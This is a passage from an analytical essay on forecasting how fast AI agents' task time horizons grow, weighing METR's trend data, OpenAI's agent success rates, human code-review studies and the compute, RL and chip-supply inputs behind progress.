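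The ECI can still be compared with time horizons by matching ECI points to doublings, because a doubling is a step of constant size on METR's curve, as a point is on Epoch's scale. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

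This agrees well with METR's estimates, but it is weak confirmation. The rule of thumb comes from METR's measurements, and any two quantities that rise steadily will appear to convert into each other at a constant rate. The ECI is more useful for extending the estimates past the point where METR's older suite became unreliable. Naam reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. This is a little below the 44 hours on METR's trend line, assuming that Todd's figure refers to 50% success. Naam thinks such figures badly overstate what the models can do in real work.

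In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection to all such comparisons. Lewis argues that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. Every measure tracks something related to capability, and could stretch or compress it. The flat section between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's scale is a good example.

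His argument is a good reason not to say that capability in general doubles every four months. It weakens a forecast of the time horizon itself less, because hours are a real unit and a model either completes 200-hour tasks half the time or does not. But it is hard to say how much a model with a 200-hour horizon could do that one with a 100-hour horizon couldn't.

### Other kinds of task

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that models in 2026 performed above the trend that had held since 2024. Its tasks differ from METR's, so the direction of the trend can be compared with METR's more reliably than the number of hours can.

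In July 2025, METR compared a wider range of fields and reported similar exponential growth in horizons in the other domains, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizons are 100 times shorter than another's is 6.6 doublings behind. If both fields improve at 3.6 months per doubling, the gap stays at two years. At seven months per doubling, it is almost four years.

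The comparison predates the 2026 models, so the similar pace it found may not have continued. Jaeho Lee's breakdown of the ECI shows that the leading companies' models have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra has the record score in mathematics, 170, but scores 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If the two sub-scores are comparable, Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the overall rate. That is small next to the differences in METR's comparison, but programs can check answers in both mathematics and software, and gaps might be larger in other fields.

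### When would models reach 200-hour tasks?

Going from 44 hours to 200 takes about 2.2 doublings. Keeping the starting point of late November 2026 and changing only the pace gives the following dates:

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 200 hours |
|---|---|
| 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | October 2027 |
| 6 months | December 2027 |

The dates are only about eight months apart because so few doublings are left, but the gap grows for more distant targets. Models would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in November 2027 if the horizon doubles every 2.1 months, in July 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in August 2029 if it doubles every six months.

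An error in the starting point shifts every date in proportion to the doubling time. For instance, if the true horizon in November was 22 hours, the 200-hour date moves from July to early November 2027 at METR's central estimate, and to June 2028 at six months per doubling. The starting point and the pace also depend on each other, which the table doesn't reflect. A steeper line through the same data is higher at the recent end, so it would reach 200 hours before April, and a shallower one would reach it after October. The dates are therefore more uncertain than METR's interval for the doubling time suggests.

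The measure may also become less meaningful for very long tasks. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that long projects are usually easier to divide than short ones. Fixing one failing test is hard to split between several people, but a month of software work can be divided among a team, and a project that takes years almost has to be.

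If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing the work and others doing the individual tasks. Measured horizons could then rise sharply without much improvement in the underlying model. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from a general understanding of it that a list of tickets doesn't contain, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Even so, the possibility is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from days to years.

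### How past extrapolations have fared

The original seven-month doubling trend was too slow. Extrapolating it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 gives a horizon of about three hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon that month was about 12 hours, and the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

Some predictions of faster progress were too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning would drive very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much, and without any very large jumps. The best measured horizon passed eight hours with Opus 4.6, six months after GPT-5's release.

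*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in 2025, included a version in which each doubling takes less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's page read that version as giving an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. In November, Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, by the end of August, when the best model scored 75%.

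The commenters were right about 2025, but the line was less far off than it looked. According to Naam, METR's chart has Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for 80% success in early 2026, only a few months later than the line predicted. The scenario has since moved ahead of METR's trend again. Naam reports that in its fast version, models can complete tasks by late 2026 that take months. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, almost eight times the 44 hours on METR's trend line.

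Cotra's forecast is the easiest to check because she gave a range. On 14 January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. She calculated that the long-run trend would bring the longest horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Since the recent pace might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

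By 5 March she considered this forecast much too conservative. METR's suite has 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later. She now guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it. This guess covered only tasks like those in METR's suite. She thought agents were already past 100 hours on some extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler.

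Cotra's January median looks far too low. METR's trend line reaches about 44 hours in late November and 57 by the end of December, above even her 80th percentile. Her revised forecast from March may turn out too high. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives almost 100 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 was well above the trend line, which is only at about 7 hours in February. For the March forecast to come true, the best model at the end of December would have to be about as far above the line as Opus 4.6 was.

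## Does the trend hold on real work?

AI agents improved quickly on real work during 2026, but they started from a much lower level than METR's time horizons suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, while METR's trend line for software tasks was above 30 hours. It is less clear whether progress on real work is also slower, because the best data come from one company and cover only seven months.

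### OpenAI's record of its own agents

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two lengths of task:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

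Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

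The rates in these figures don't closely match how easily a program can check the answer. Serving code has the lowest rate even though engineers can test whether it is fast and correct, while communication has a fairly high rate despite being hard to score. Task length may partly explain this, since checking on a training run could take minutes and rewriting a serving system could take days.

### What the success rates measure

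METR uses a fixed suite of tasks, while OpenAI's figures cover whatever its researchers happened to request, and both the success rates and the human times are estimates. Some failures may be due to an ambiguous or impossible request or a broken tool rather than the agent. Some work counted as successful may also be flawed. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

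The tasks also changed. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks in both March and October. If researchers delegate only serving-code tasks in March, but 40% monitoring and 60% serving-code tasks in October, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved.

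The bias could also go the other way, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. The mix of tasks very probably changed, because researchers were using agents so much more. Infobae reports that the average researcher ran 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI could largely remove this problem by giving its newest agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

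### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI estimate to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

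For comparison, Naam projects METR's 80% horizon from models' ECI scores. The projections are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his figures for those companies. These extrapolations are reasonable, because METR's trend line was at about 34 hours for 50% success in mid-October and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which gives about 6 to 8.5 hours.

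The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers to each task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who already know the company's code and methods. If newcomers at OpenAI would take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as they did on METR's own code, a task that takes a newcomer nine hours would take an insider between 30 minutes and 1 hour 48 minutes. The gap to Naam's 16 minutes would then shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of about two to seven.

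Naam considers this explanation but says the difference between newcomers and experts, which he puts at up to tenfold, is too small to explain the gap. That is probably true of this difference alone, but METR's studies of human code review, described below, suggest that a stricter standard than automatic scoring can shorten a horizon by another factor of six or seven. Multiplied, the two adjustments could account for all of the gap. They come from small studies of other projects and may partly overlap, so this shows only that the gap doesn't have to mean METR's measurements are wrong.

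Whatever the reason for the gap, the shorter figures are the better guide for a company that wants to know how much of its experts' work an agent can take over. For a forecast, it matters more whether the gap stays the same size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, real work at OpenAI would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. That delay will keep growing if progress is slower on real work than on the benchmark.

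### Is the gap widening?

Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Google has published figures for only one period, so its figures can't be used to check his finding.

OpenAI's headline figures allow a rough check. Taking the middle of each band as the task length (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes) gives two points for each month, which is just enough to fit METR's curve. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the agents' odds of success. In October, it cut them by only 37%. The horizons depend on whether that change in slope is real:

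| Assumption | Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope changed | 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Slope changed | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same average slope | 50% | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| Same average slope | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

If the slope really changed, agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones, their 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's, and their 80% horizon hardly grew. If the slope didn't change, both horizons grew about as fast as METR's. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The October estimate of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, since he used more detailed data and adjusted it.

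An 80% horizon is also a poor measure of progress when some requests are impossible. If one request in ten can't be carried out, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. It could become much better at long tasks and still gain little on this measure. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it's hard to know how large the adjustment should be.

Naam is right that agents at OpenAI were still unreliable on short tasks. His evidence that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend is weaker, because the same figures can give a doubling time of either 3.5 or 19 months. Changes in what researchers delegate to agents could affect either estimate.

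### Would maintainers accept the code?

Two METR studies compared automated scoring with human review. In the first, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real issues from open-source software projects and passed the automated tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). METR then checked each submission for missing functionality, inadequate tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. It counted a submission as complete only if it had none of these problems, and no submission met that standard.

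The second study, from March 2026, was larger. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes how Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from the benchmark. The solutions came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

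Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so the team also gave them human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and the team adjusted the models' results to that baseline. Even after the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than their automated score. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or broke other code, but a meaningful share failed to fix the original problem despite passing the tests.

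The Decoder reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes by the automated score but 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgment, a difference of between two and three doublings. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, which supports Naam's view that the gap is widening. The team considered the evidence for this slower improvement statistically weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, and it comes from only five models, all from before 2026.

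Human contributors normally revise their code after a maintainer first reviews it, but the models in this study had no chance to do so. The 8-minute horizon therefore describes finished work from a single submission, and a model that received the reviewers' comments might do considerably better.

### Do developers work faster with AI?

An agent can save people time on tasks it can't finish alone, but if someone has to check everything it does, it can waste time even when it often succeeds. METR tested whether AI tools speed up software developers in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

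METR began a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks on which they especially wanted to use it.

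The first trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, so a survey in which staff praise their agents is weak evidence of a speed-up. The trial is much weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026. The best models in early 2025 had time horizons of about an hour on METR's suite, and the developers were experts in their own code, so AI could help them relatively little.

### Work that needs judgment

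In their November 2026 evaluation, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that no program can easily score. In one, models designed new tests of AI capability and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

On the first task, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design could be competent enough to pass the bar without being one that METR would want to run, but they are hard to reconcile if the bar was supposed to mark a useful design. On either reading, the models improved over the year and still produced nothing that clearly helped METR's researchers.

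That is too little to estimate a doubling time. There is no natural way to measure the size of a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above", and Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR has also tested whether agents make good use of larger budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it. METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

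METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each further 1% gain in speed. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work.

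The human cost is very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on a model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements. Still, the agents fell behind even though the contest's automatic score made success easy to check. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but many were not very original.

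*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a separate experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

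Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But some failures had little to do with taste, such as when the agents ignored explicit limits on paper length and instructions about how long to spend exploring. Better scaffolds might fix these failures more easily than they could fix poor research judgment.

### Are METR's tasks too artificial?

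Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so unrealistic that its chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He points to differences from real work that METR itself had listed: all the tasks are scored automatically, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

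METR replies that realism affects models' performance more than their rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This answers only part of the objection, because no task had more than eight of the features, and the team thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The comparison therefore can't show how quickly models are improving on the messiest work. OpenAI's figures are better evidence on that point and show a large improvement, but they have all the problems of an uncontrolled set of tasks.

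Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine, and that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and rather low standard. The choice of standard matters little for the trend, since METR's 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. The objection to working time is only partly right. Models do fail more often on METR's longer tasks, but a horizon measured on one kind of work can't simply be applied to another.

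Measured horizons can also underestimate what agents can do on some kinds of work. Besides the compiler, Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or moved a very large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' horizons would have suggested, perhaps because the specifications were clear and the agents had little need to work out what the user wanted. In the same year, however, agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

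## What has driven the growth, and can its inputs keep growing?

The growth has come from more computing power for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and each task, and from more efficient training methods. RL and longer reasoning probably caused most of the speed-up that began in 2024. Expanding RL added little to training costs at first because it started from almost nothing, so some forecasters expected progress to slow once RL made up a large share of those costs. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, probably in part because pretraining was improving quickly again. But training compute can't keep growing 5× a year for long unless chip production speeds up.

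### Pretraining compute

More pretraining compute lets a developer train a larger model on more text, which makes the model better at predicting text and at many other tasks. OpenAI increased pretraining compute by a factor of 1,000,000 between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In early 2025, OpenAI increased it by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, but quietly retired the model.

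Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause that followed. One was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. The other reason was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

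Training compute at the leading companies has still grown 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5× a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. These multiply to 5.2×, so about three-quarters of the doublings in compute come from spending more money.

Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. If the trend held, the largest run in November 2026 would be more than eight times as big, but developers rarely publish enough information to check.

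### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the best public evidence so far of how much pretraining has improved. Its author, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on an internal collection of code that the company keeps out of training. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of *L* means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e<sup>−*L*</sup>:

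| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. If that is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

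Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a better model could get the same score as a worse one. Mowshowitz mentions this concern and reports that Toby Ord also suspects an artefact in the shape of the graph, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A single tokenizer change before GPT-4o wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026. Microsoft has also reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, using OpenAI's data and tokenizer, which is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

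These losses can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It is above zero, since some of the tokens in any text are unpredictable. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7. The losses also don't reflect anything a model gains from writing out its reasoning.

### More efficient training methods

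Better methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates from METR's time horizons that these gains have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3.5 each year. This estimate includes gains from post-training, which estimates based on pretraining loss alone leave out. Its interval runs from about 2× to 37×, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of 2× to 6× but too wide to narrow it much.

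Developers may differ greatly in efficiency at any one time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* claims that the company can match several open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2, with 16 to 29 times less compute. If efficiency improves 3.5× a year, that gap would equal two to three years of progress. However, Magic is assessing its own system, and the comparison uses prediction loss rather than how well the models do useful work.

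### Why cheap RL may have been a one-off

Early reasoning models used so little RL that it added only about 1% to the cost of training, according to Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Developers could therefore increase it tenfold while adding only about 9% to the total, and even a hundredfold increase only doubled it. The table shows what happens to a model's training compute as RL grows and pretraining stays fixed at 1:

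| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated in November 2025 that RL had grown about a million-fold in total while at most doubling the cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the whole cost by about a million.

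The dollar cost rises even sooner than the table suggests, because RL uses chips less fully. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining runs at 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and RL at 5–20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation.

Ord also argues that RL gives poor returns. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Both show how the score on a mathematics competition rose as compute increased roughly 100-fold. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute, or about half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

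Later models seemed to follow the same pattern. For o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL training raised the score from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens. Ord concludes that ten times more RL improves performance about as much as three times more inference. He estimates, more roughly, that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL.

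Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of RL's benefit comes through longer outputs, but does not accept that Ord's slope is a fixed property of RL. OpenAI removed the compute figures from its original charts, and the comparison uses only a few data points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In separate, much smaller experiments, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one, GRPO. A slope twice as steep as Ord's would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold.

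The argument that RL could be scaled up cheaply only once doesn't depend on Ord's exact slope. Developers can't again scale up RL a hundredfold for 10% of the cost of pretraining. A better method only changes how much progress they get from each further tenfold increase in RL.

### Did progress slow in 2026?

Kourabi and Patel (SemiAnalysis, January 2026) wrote that increases in RL compute were still producing major capability gains. There is good evidence that reasoning models drove the speed-up. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since their introduction, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers also put much more effort into reasoning models, so the difference isn't a clean measure of the effect of RL.

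Around the same time, some forecasters predicted that horizons would go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027. They reasoned that the companies had gained about two years of ordinary progress from RL at little extra cost. After two years, horizons that double every three and a half months are about ten times as long as they would be if they doubled every seven.

The 2026 results don't fit an early slowdown. If time horizons had doubled every seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, the best model would have reached about 17.5 hours in November 2026. A gradual slowdown averaging five months per doubling would have given about 28 hours. METR's trend line was at about 44 hours, although that figure depends on estimates of how long the longest tasks take humans.

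Horizons at 80% success looked more like a slowdown for a while, rising only from 20 minutes for o3 to 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 over the last eight months of 2025. Then Opus 4.6 reached about an hour and Claude Mythos Preview about four hours.

Ord could still be right about RL. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly just as the cheap expansion of RL should have been ending, so a new source of progress may have replaced the old one. More efficient RL would also explain the results. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how much RL compute the companies used in 2026, which they keep confidential. The predicted slowdown in 2027 could still happen.

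### Inference compute per task

RL also taught models to make good use of much longer reasoning. In an example Ord draws from Epoch AI's data, the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 did slightly better than its likely base model when both wrote the same amount, and far better when it wrote about 30 times as much. Training is a one-time cost for the developer, but the longer output makes every use more expensive.

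That cost falls quickly for any fixed level of capability. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold. That is a rate of about 5× a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough general estimate of 5× to 10×. Smaller models that learn from larger ones often do especially well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly on real work.

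Supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the underlying compute capacity grew 2.6×. But the same collection reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year of monthly doublings would multiply their use by 4,096, so that pace can't last long. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A company short of chips has to divide them among serving customers, running its researchers' agents and training new models.

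### Do longer tasks cost more than they are worth?

METR's charts don't show what the agents cost. If horizons triple each year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the cost of agents relative to people stays the same. If that cost grows faster, part of the trend comes from spending more on each task. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, raises this possibility and finds moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work is rising for the best models.

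An analysis published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, comes to the opposite conclusion. It finds that across successive leading models, the cost of running an agent at its 50% horizon hasn't risen relative to the cost of a person. Among the tasks agents complete, longer ones aren't more expensive relative to a person either.

Even when the Redwood analysis limited agents' spending to 1/32 of the human cost of each task, horizons still doubled about every three months. If a person costs $150 an hour, that limit is less than $5 per hour of human work. Rising spending therefore can't be the main cause of the trend on METR's tasks. If companies spent more per task, horizons might become even longer.

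Agents are much less competitive on open-ended work. METR (2026) ran an expenditure-horizon test on the NanoGPT speedrun, counting the combined cost of labour, experiments and tokens. Above $3,300, people were more cost-effective than the best agent. The Decoder compares this with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

The agents started from a highly optimised program, so the easy improvements had already been made. METR also didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or Fable 5, or agents working with people. Even so, the result is compatible with Redwood's, because an agent can be very cheap on tasks it can do and still gain little from a larger budget on a task that needs new ideas.

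### How slower compute growth would affect horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of what would happen to time horizons if compute growth slowed. A model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and training methods improve through experiments that themselves use compute. Since compute and horizons had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the authors derive that

growth rate of horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

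where both rates are logarithmic and *c* is a constant. Halving the number of compute doublings in a year would therefore halve the number of horizon doublings. This follows partly from the assumption that progress in methods depends on experimental compute and not on labour. When the authors added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They explicitly leave out the possibility that AI labour could drive runaway progress without more compute.

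To check the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which the developer used nearly the same methods with different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. On that slope, ten times more effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. But they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

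Their worked case uses OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the progress comes after the slowdown. If the returns to compute also diminish, for which there is weak evidence from the largest Llama and Qwen models, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

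The 2033 date now looks much too late. A working month is about 170 hours, fewer than two doublings above METR's trend line for November 2026. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach that length by early 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. The faster pace since 2024 is also a problem for the forecasting model. Compute growth didn't speed up with it, so the constant *c* must have changed and could change again.

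### Chips, power and money

The world's supply of chips is growing much more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Training compute can grow 5× a year only if developers train for longer or devote a larger share of the world's chips to each run.

Longer training runs account for some of the growth. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). A developer planning a longer run than that would probably do better to start later, with newer chips and methods.

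The rest of the difference, about 1.4× a year, must come from concentrating more chips on each run. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the top companies were still using only part of the world's AI compute, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to take more of it. Once they have a much larger share, which might take only a few years, growth in their compute will depend more directly on total chip production.

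Applying the proportional rule to METR's latest doubling time gives a rough idea of the effect:

| Growth in training compute | What has stopped growing | Compute doubles every | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Nothing | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 3.6× a year | Length of training runs | 6.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 2.5× a year | Length of runs and share of chips | 9 months | 6.3 months |

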